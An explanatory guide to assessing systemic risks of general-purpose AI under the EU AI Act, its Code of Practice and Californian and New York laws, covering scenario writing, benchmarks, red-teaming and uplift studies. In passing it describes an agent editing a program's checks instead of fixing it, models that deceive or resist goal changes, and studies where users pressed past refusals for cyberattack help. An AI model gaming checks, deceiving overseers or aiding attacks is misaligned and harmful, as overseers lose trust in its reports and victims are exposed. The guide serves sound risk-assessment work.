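# Assessing the risks of general-purpose AI: methods, codes of practice and international standards

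## What must be assessed, and the ideas an assessment rests on

A risk assessment of a general-purpose AI model is a structured judgement of which severe harms the model could contribute to, how probable and grave those harms are, and whether the developer should go ahead. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Leading developers first made such assessments voluntarily. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required developers of the most advanced models to make them since August 2025. California has had a narrower law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws specify which risks count and what a developer must publish or report, but leave most of the method open.

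### Models and systems

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and interface through which people use it. The same model can run in a customer-service chatbot and in a program that writes and executes code, but these systems have different users, safeguards and ways of failing. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the AI Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

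Methods for assessing a single-purpose product are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Someone assessing software that analyses chest X-rays knows who will use it, on which patients and for what decision, so they can list the likely failures and test for each. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, because users choose what to use it for and other companies connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. The assessor therefore has to start with what the model can do, then work out who might use it, with what equipment, and to what effect.

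That reasoning must extend beyond the model itself. The most detailed European guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary document of July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces in full. The Code applies to models, not systems, but its signatories accept that an assessment should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs, so far as they can reasonably foresee them. "Model" in the Code also usually means several versions, including the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use, so testing only the public release is not enough.

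### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is injury, damage or loss. In safety engineering, a hazard is anything that could cause harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in the control software of water utilities and write code that exploits them. That capability is a hazard. If the developer gives the model only to the utilities' own engineers, who use it to repair their systems, the chance of a successful attack may be 1 in 10,000 a year. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download while most utilities still run unrepaired software, the chance may be 1 in 50. Let a successful attack cost €200 million in both cases. The expected loss is then €20,000 a year in one case and €4 million in the other, from a model with exactly the same abilities.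 (The figures are invented, and real assessments rarely have numbers this clean.)

The Code calls a hazard of this sort a "systemic risk source" and sorts these sources by kind. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as planning over long periods or operating autonomously. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are what its tools and setting allow it to do, and the Code lists them alongside other circumstances, such as the number of users, how the developer releases the model, and the balance between attackers and defenders. Some of the listed capabilities, like processing images as well as text, are harmless in most uses. A test that finds a dangerous capability therefore supplies only one input to the assessment. A new tool or a new group of users can also raise the risk while the model stays the same.

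### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act's duties concern "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk that meets three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they damage, or could foreseeably damage, people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

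High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field advances. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

Nobody can directly measure whether a model is "high-impact", so the law uses training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, as it stood on 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the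 model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

Few people defend the proxy. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that the duties would fall on about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned in a statement published with it that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities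 for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, though Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a compute threshold can miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch a large one that hardly anyone relies on. They also object to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk lies in the way failures spread between institutions, while the Act ties it to the abilities of the most advanced single models. Less advanced models can also cause large-scale discrimination or manipulation.

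Raising the threshold would address the criticism from the Code's chairs, but it would leave even more of what worries Hacker and colleagues outside the rules. Both sides agree that the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. An assessor should therefore use the 10^25 threshold to judge whether the duties are likely to apply, not to estimate the risk.

### What EU providers must do

The duties themselves are short. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page sets them out with the legal definitions alongside. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

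- evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and document those attempts;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
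- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify a standardised protocol. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request) is published. Those who follow neither must show that they comply by other adequate means.

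The word "development" matters for companies that keep their strongest models in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model seems to exempt such models, because it leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before release. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

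Article 55 does not list the risks to examine. The Code fills part of that gap with four "specified" systemic risks, which every signatory must include in its assessment:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: the model helps to bring about attacks or accidents, for instance by letting less skilled people make such weapons or by increasing the damage they do.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
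- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

These four risks are a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks under the Act's broad headings. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power.

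### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines the law's central term, "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Popular summaries that give the threshold as "50 deaths" are too narrow, because serious injuries also count.

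The incident must also take one of three forms. The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. California's definition is narrower than the Code because it omits manipulation and covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group directed a model through every step of an attack on a hospital network, the case would fit the Code's cyber offence but apparently not California's definition.

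SB 53 also excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model). The exclusion focuses attention on uplift, which is how much more people can achieve, or how much greater the risk is, with the AI than without it. The baseline for that comparison can include a textbook but not a rival developer's chatbot.

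Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments repeal and replace the earlier article, so descriptions from 2025 may not match the law. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Polk confirms. Large developers must register by the same date through a portal that the state opened in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to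 Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Both states require large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish summaries of their assessments with each new frontier model. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their own internal use of these models, by default every three months. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

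| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Significant impact on the Union market; no fixed figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| Training computation | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developer's revenue | No threshold | Fullest duties above $500 million a year | Fullest duties above $500 million a year |
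| Incident reports | Without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| In effect | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, which takes effect in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The states acted even though President Trump warned them against regulating AI, as Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes. For a developer that sells in all these markets, an assessment built for the EU will cover most of what the American definitions require, but not the other way round.

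### The order of an assessment

The Code sets out the work as a loop:

1. Identify the systemic risks that could stem from the model, and write risk scenarios, which describe how the model could contribute to each harm.
2. Analyse each risk. This means gathering background information, testing the model, setting out the steps from its abilities to real harm, and estimating probability and severity.
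3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for error and change.
4. Mitigate if they are not, by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model.
5. Reassess, starting again from identification.

A provider that has signed the Code must complete the full process at least before it places a model on the EU market, and again when later changes undermine the original conclusions. Between full rounds, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of computation or the model gains access to new tools. California and New York do not prescribe this sequence, but they require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company.

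Under deadline pressure, a developer that has blocked one route to a harm can easily skip the return to identification in the last step and only rerun the test that exposed that route. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about pathogens does not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the weights, and testing only the filter will not reveal that scenario.

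## Identifying the risks and writing scenarios

Before anyone can test for a danger like the stolen weights, someone has to think of it. Commitment 2 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the Code's signatories a procedure for this:

1. List candidate risks under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must draw on the Code's examples, which include harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democratic processes. They must also consider past incidents, near misses and warnings from the AI Office.
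2. Examine the nature and sources of each candidate. A risk deserves more attention if it grows with the model's abilities or reach, moves faster than people can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage.
3. Keep the candidates that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.
4. Add the four specified risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), whatever the earlier steps found.
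5. Write scenarios for every risk on the resulting list.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this as a two-track approach, with the first three steps as one track and the fourth as the other.

The third step can remove serious harms from consideration. A model that gives wrong advice about medication may hurt many people, and the error may spread through every app built on the model. But weaker models make the same mistake, so a provider can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and exclude it. It would be harder to exclude the risk that a model automates most AI research and gives one company a lasting lead, because only the most advanced models could do that.

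The Code requires signatories to write an "appropriate" number of scenarios, in appropriate detail, and gives little further guidance. Yet the scenarios affect the work that follows. For example, when a provider tests its model, it must be at least as good at bringing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in its scenarios would be, so the requirement is weaker if those attackers are all amateurs.

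### Evidence gathered without the model

Much of the evidence for the first step exists before anyone runs the model. The Code calls this "model-independent information" and lists sources such as incident databases, literature reviews, market analyses, forecasts and interviews.

Incident records show which harms people have already caused and how, but they are incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who worried about selective reporting. Records often show that an attack happened but not which tools the attacker used, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role even when other sources confirm it. Estimating uplift also requires a baseline of recent attacks carried out without AI, which will become harder to find as attackers quietly adopt it.

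Literature and forecasts can cover harms that nobody has recorded yet. A forecast of computing costs might show that a criminal group will soon be able to afford an operation that only a state can pay for today. The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for such harms and have signatories extrapolate trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. Market analyses show what rival models can already do.

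Experts can explain how harm happens when incident records do not. A fraud investigator, for example, knows where schemes usually fail. But Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate against, so interviews cannot fully replace records. Interviews with members of the public, including vulnerable groups, can reveal effects that a developer's staff would not see, such as what happens to people who confide in a chatbot every night.

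### Three ways to search

A catalogue of known risks is the most convenient place to start. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), built at MIT, now holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It sorts them by cause (whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment) and by domain, from discrimination to weapons development. This helps because authors use the same words for different things. For example, a "privacy" risk may mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government surveils people.

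The repository works well as a checklist for finding risks a provider has missed. But its entries are categories, and most don't specify an actor or a route to harm. It also includes only risks that earlier authors thought of. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7% of the frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. These figures measure how much attention a risk has received, so an assessor should not use them to rank risks by danger. The same risk can also appear under more than one heading. Manipulation, for example, appears both under influence at scale and under fraud and targeted manipulation.

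In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) generate scenarios by combining actors, targets and methods, which they take from established lists where these exist. For cyberattacks, the actors range from hobbyists to the most capable states, the targets are sectors of critical infrastructure, and the methods are types of attack seen in real incidents, which gives 560 combinations. The researchers then remove implausible combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour those that have been common in the past, while keeping a few novel elements. They also check that the remaining set covers the main ways AI helps attackers, which are improving attacks, increasing their number and enabling attacks that were previously impossible. Cybersecurity experts review the selection.

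The third method starts from the AI system and its surroundings. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to trace how a nuclear plant could fail. They divide the search into four "aspects": the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge (of biology or human psychology, for instance), its affordances, and the domains of life where harm could land. The assessor then examines them in several ways:

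- Take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. This also works for the affected domains. If a society's shared sources of knowledge weaken, an existing model may be able to do damage that it could not do before.
- Look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. The two can combine, as when a system skilfully carries out an unsafe plan.
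- Look at aspects together. Strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network may allow an attack that no two of them would.

The assessor also traces each path forwards and backwards. An event tree starts from a capability and branches into its possible consequences, while a fault tree starts from a harm and works back to what must have happened for it to occur.

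Murray and colleagues call the result systematic but "potentially overwhelming". A list of 50 aspects, for example, contains 1,225 pairs. Wisakanto and colleagues accept shallower analysis of each path in order to cover more paths, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues chose depth over breadth because they found that they could estimate scenarios credibly only when these were very detailed.

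The better method depends on the risk. Cybersecurity has MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the steps attackers take, and Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Combination is therefore a good method for cyber offence, the only area where Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth. They believe it will extend to the other specified risks, but do not claim this for bias or effects on the labour market. For manipulation and loss of control, an assessor has fewer lists to combine and is probably better off starting from the aspects. With either method, the MIT catalogue is useful at the end to check for gaps.

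### From a vague worry to a testable scenario

The statement "Someone could use the model to manipulate an election" is too vague for any test result to confirm or refute. Wisakanto and colleagues work backwards from mass manipulation to advanced psychological modelling, and from there to sophisticated reasoning combined with knowledge of human behaviour. This helps the assessor choose which abilities to test, but does not establish who would use them or how.

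An assessor can make a risk more specific by adding an actor, a target and a means. For example, a small political group with no professional staff uses the model to hold long private conversations, through invented personas, with undecided voters in one region, and tries to persuade them not to vote. This scenario fits the Code's description of harmful manipulation, which stresses repeated exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The assessor can then break the scenario into steps and identify the evidence relevant to each.

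| What has to happen | Evidence for or against |
|---|---|
| The model cooperates despite its safeguards | Tests of the model with and without safeguards |
| The personas survive long enough to hold conversations | Platforms' records of removed accounts; past influence campaigns |
| Voters reply and keep talking | Past campaigns; surveys |
| The conversations change what voters intend to do | A controlled study with consenting adults and a fictional ballot |
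| Enough voters stay at home to affect the result | Turnout and winning margins in earlier elections |

Only the safeguards and the persuasive effect require testing the model itself. The persuasion study should compare the model with what the group could do without it, perhaps using a leaflet or an untrained volunteer, and question participants again some weeks later. If the model does no better than the leaflet, or the effect has disappeared by then, the provider has grounds to rate the risk in this scenario as low. The provider would still need other scenarios, because the Code's definition also covers the manipulation of powerful decision-makers, where one successful conversation could be enough.

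Assessors must judge how finely to divide a scenario. Murray and colleagues split a step until an expert can estimate each part, and leave out anything that would help the attacker but is not necessary. Faked video therefore does not belong in the table, since the group could succeed without it. They also warn against splitting too far. An expert asked whether voters will reply, rather than whether they will reply to one particular opening message, can allow for many kinds of approach, including some the assessor never considered.

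### How the search fails

Assessors tend to choose scenarios for which they have data. Jackson and colleagues observe that scenario writing and statistical estimation often proceed separately, so what is quantified depends more on the availability of data than on causal importance. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection leaned towards historically common scenarios, although experts had also suggested novel ones, such as an AI agent using an AI worm to attack autonomous vehicles, in which the actor, target and means are all new. They defend this bias by arguing that novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the 12 months their estimates cover. This argument is reasonable for ransomware, because last year's attacks are a fair guide to next year's. It is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download and keep, and it does not help with loss of control,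 which has almost no precedent.

Omitting routes to harm lowers the total risk estimate. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term to allow for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, and do not claim to have included every route. Suppose that two listed routes each have a 1% chance of succeeding in a year, and that a third, which nobody thought of, has a 2% chance. The assessor will report a total of about 2% when the true figure is about 4%. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. That assumes the estimates for the listed routes are not too high. A lower bound can help a developer choose between safeguards, but it cannot show that a risk is below a limit.

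There are also no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient, according to Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray and Wisakanto. They report that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity. The Code's word "appropriate" does not define what is sufficient, and one of its provisions gives providers a reason to write fewer scenarios. A provider can do less work on a new model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, and one condition is that the provider foresees no materially different scenario. This condition is easier to meet if the provider has written few scenarios, because it will find few differences.

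A reviewer can ask which scenarios the first team discarded and why. The reviewer can also ask a second team, which has not seen the first list, to work backwards from the worst harms. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend this backward search partly as a check on the forward one. If the second team keeps finding serious new routes to harm, the first list was incomplete.

### Should discrimination and democracy be on the mandatory list?

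The Code requires providers to consider discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and most other matters of fundamental rights, but providers may then decide that these do not meet the legal definition of systemic risk. If a provider decides that one does, it may assess that risk using criteria other than measurable risk tiers where such tiers are unsuitable, whereas tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks.

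The chairs' statement on the Code gives the legal reasoning behind a narrow list, though it does not discuss this choice directly. The chairs consider the link to capabilities at or beyond the frontier central to the definition of systemic risk, and they urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to that frontier. Ordinary bias does not fit this definition, because weaker models show it too. The drafters also based the four specified risks on "international approaches" mentioned in recital 110 of the AI Act, and noted that other EU laws complement the Code. They did cover democracy in part, since their description of harmful manipulation mentions damage to democratic processes and the exploitation of people's protected characteristics.

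Like Hacker and colleagues, Gardhouse and colleagues object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They cite studies in which language models well behind the frontier associated Muslims with violence, or ranked job applicants differently by race and gender. If providers attribute such harms to the companies that use their models, the harms may escape scrutiny at the stage where intervention would work best. Recital 110 also supports the drafters less than it seems to, because it names disinformation and harm to privacy among the risks that international approaches have identified. Researchers' lists of systemic risks are broader too. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, reproduced in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026), has 13 categories, including democracy, discrimination and fundamental rights.

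The other EU laws do not yet fill the gap. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act's fundamental rights impact assessments mainly cover public services, credit and insurance, and leave out most private employers.

The text of the Act supports the drafters more than their critics on everyday bias, and much of the critics' complaint is really with the Act itself. But whether a risk is specific to frontier models depends on the scenario, not the risk's category. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that manages an entire recruitment process, choosing its own tools and filtering candidates with little human involvement. A weaker model could not do that job, and if many employers used the same agent, an applicant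 would face the same biases at each company. A provider that rules out discrimination because older models were also biased, without considering a scenario like this one, has not properly carried out the third step.

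## Testing the model

A provider knows from its scenarios which abilities and tendencies to look for. It then runs model evaluations, which include any test of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. The Code's signatories may choose among many methods, as long as these are at least state of the art and suit the model and the risk. They must also include open-ended testing to look for behaviour that they did not predict in any scenario.

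Software can run a set of questions within hours, while a laboratory trial may occupy 150 people for two months. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers by the AI testing organisation METR, therefore starts with automated screening and moves to more intensive tests if the screening, monitoring or incident reports raise concerns. This order saves money, but if the screening misses an ability, no further tests follow. A developer should therefore set a low threshold for further testing and accept some false alarms.

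### Question sets

A question set is a fixed list of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers can run it cheaply on every new version of a model and compare the results. Question sets mostly measure knowledge. If a model cannot answer the questions an attacker would need answered, it probably cannot help that attacker much. A high score is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because the model may know how a procedure works but be unable to carry it out or guide a beginner through it.

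Popular benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, also contain few or no questions on most of the risks in the Code. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, which mainly cover general knowledge, reasoning and social bias. The researchers compared an AI model's labels with those of experts on a sample of 597 questions, then used the model to label the capabilities and propensities that each question tests. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 tested CBRN capabilities. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research.

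The researchers then grouped the labels under the Code's four specified risks. They counted 88.2% of the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN weapons, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The manipulation figure is far too high because it includes every question about bias or "hallucination" (false statements presented as fact), and the labelling treated a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

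However, the six benchmarks leave out the specialised tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues' survey of company documents lists a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, but they did not include it in the analysis. The zeros they report therefore apply only to general benchmarks, not to every test a developer runs.

Newer work starts from the risks instead. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) chose 19 public benchmarks to cover the four specified risks, though they concede that coverage is still uneven. They ran 1,188 items from these benchmarks on 18 models. Because models may have seen the published items in training, the researchers based the overall safety scores on altered versions and used scores on the original wording only for comparison. They altered the items by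 rewording each one four ways and by using a simulated setting with documents and an earlier conversation. When they counted only the least safe response to each item, instead of the average, the models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

That fall could be due to chance rather than wording. If a model responds safely at random 80% of the time, whatever the wording, its average score will be 80, but the chance that all five responses to an item are safe is 0.8^5, or about 33%. To separate the effect of wording from chance, a tester would also have to repeat the same wording five times. The worst case still matters for misuse, because an attacker can keep asking. Rewording can also change what an item tests. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm. The share was lowest for items on manipulation.

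### Agent tasks

An agent task gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes two common forms of cybersecurity task in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent solves a security puzzle in an isolated environment, often by breaking into a test machine and retrieving hidden text. In a cyber range, it must move through a simulated network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests on two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

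If an agent completes a task, that is direct evidence that the model can do the work, at least under test conditions. Failure is harder to interpret, so evaluators should record how far the agent got. Two models might both fail a 32-step attack, one after completing 30 steps and the other after three, but only the first might succeed with a little human help.

Agent tasks cost more than question sets because engineers have to build the environments and each run uses far more computation. They also simplify reality. The agent is given an explicit goal, which a real attacker would have to work out, and its training data may include published solutions. Cyber ranges often have no defenders to notice the attack and respond. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers' results are hard to compare because they equip their agents with different tools and prompts.

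### Red-teaming and open-ended exploration

In red-teaming, specialists try to make the model cause or assist a particular harm, and adapt their approach to its answers. A virologist may notice that a vague-looking reply contains the one correction a struggling beginner needs, which an automatic scorer would miss. One success shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs, and another team may get a different result, so red-teaming is a poor way to compare models.

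In open-ended exploration, testers have no fixed target and look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. For example, a tester might ask an agent to repair a program and notice that it has edited the program's automatic checks instead. The team could then measure how often this happens across 200 similar repair jobs, and add a scenario in which an agent conceals faulty work. The main resource exploration requires is skilled people's time. When testers find nothing, readers can judge that result only if the team has recorded who searched, for how long and with what tools.

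### Human uplift studies

Tests of the model alone do not measure how much it would help a person. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the AI or a control group without it, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, run for RAND, an American research institute. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cyberattack challenges, including three complete "attack chains". Half the participants could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

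Differences between the groups in completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences may also be due to chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because it gave beginners some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

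Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about the difference between the two groups. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The study therefore measured what people could get from models that sometimes refused, which may be less than a criminal could get from a model without safeguards.

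The results were out of date within a month of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. The human participants had eight hours and used the 2025 models as chatbots.

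The follow-up changed both the models and the tools around them, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Some of the help that the first study did not find may already have been available in 2025 to people with better tools. The follow-up had no control group, but it hardly needed one because the first study had already shown that people without AI almost never completed the harder chains.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 novices access to a laboratory and five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or almost 24,000 hours of participants' time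 if everyone had attended every session. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. However, the AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Researchers can cut costs by moving the tasks to a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 10 people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, did coding and agent tasks, typically one each. This kind of study can measure planning and problem-solving, but not the manual skill that Hong and colleagues' participants needed.

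Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees described several problems that are rare or milder in drug trials:

- The provider may change the model during the study, sometimes without notice, so that participants tested in different weeks have in effect received different treatments.
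- People in the control group can easily use a chatbot in secret. Hong and colleagues lent participants restricted laptops, yet 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasional AI use. Excluding these people did not change the conclusions.
- Researchers cannot recruit terrorists or professional criminals, so they use students or professionals with different motives.
- A study can cover only a few routes to harm. Finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.
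- Users get better at working with AI, so a result from this year may understate what the same model will enable later.

A provider can prevent a model from changing or being withdrawn during a study by keeping one version available throughout. But researchers cannot easily repeat a trial for the next model, because they have to recruit new participants each time.

### How much a null result shows

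Suppose an agent attempts a task 10 times and never succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in four would fail all 10 attempts about 6% of the time. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 attempts without success, and to about 0.3% after 1,000. For larger samples, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

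A 3% success rate is less reassuring the more often an attacker can try. At a true success rate of 3%, 100 attempts produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97^100), and 23 attempts are enough for even odds. A 97% failure rate is tolerable for a criminal who attacks thousands of servers automatically, but not for someone who needs eight weeks in a laboratory for each attempt.

The calculation is too optimistic when attempts are not independent. A model that lacks the skill for one task will probably fail it every time. Running 10 tasks 10 times each may therefore provide closer to 10 attempts' worth of evidence than 100 about whether the model can do tasks of this kind at all.

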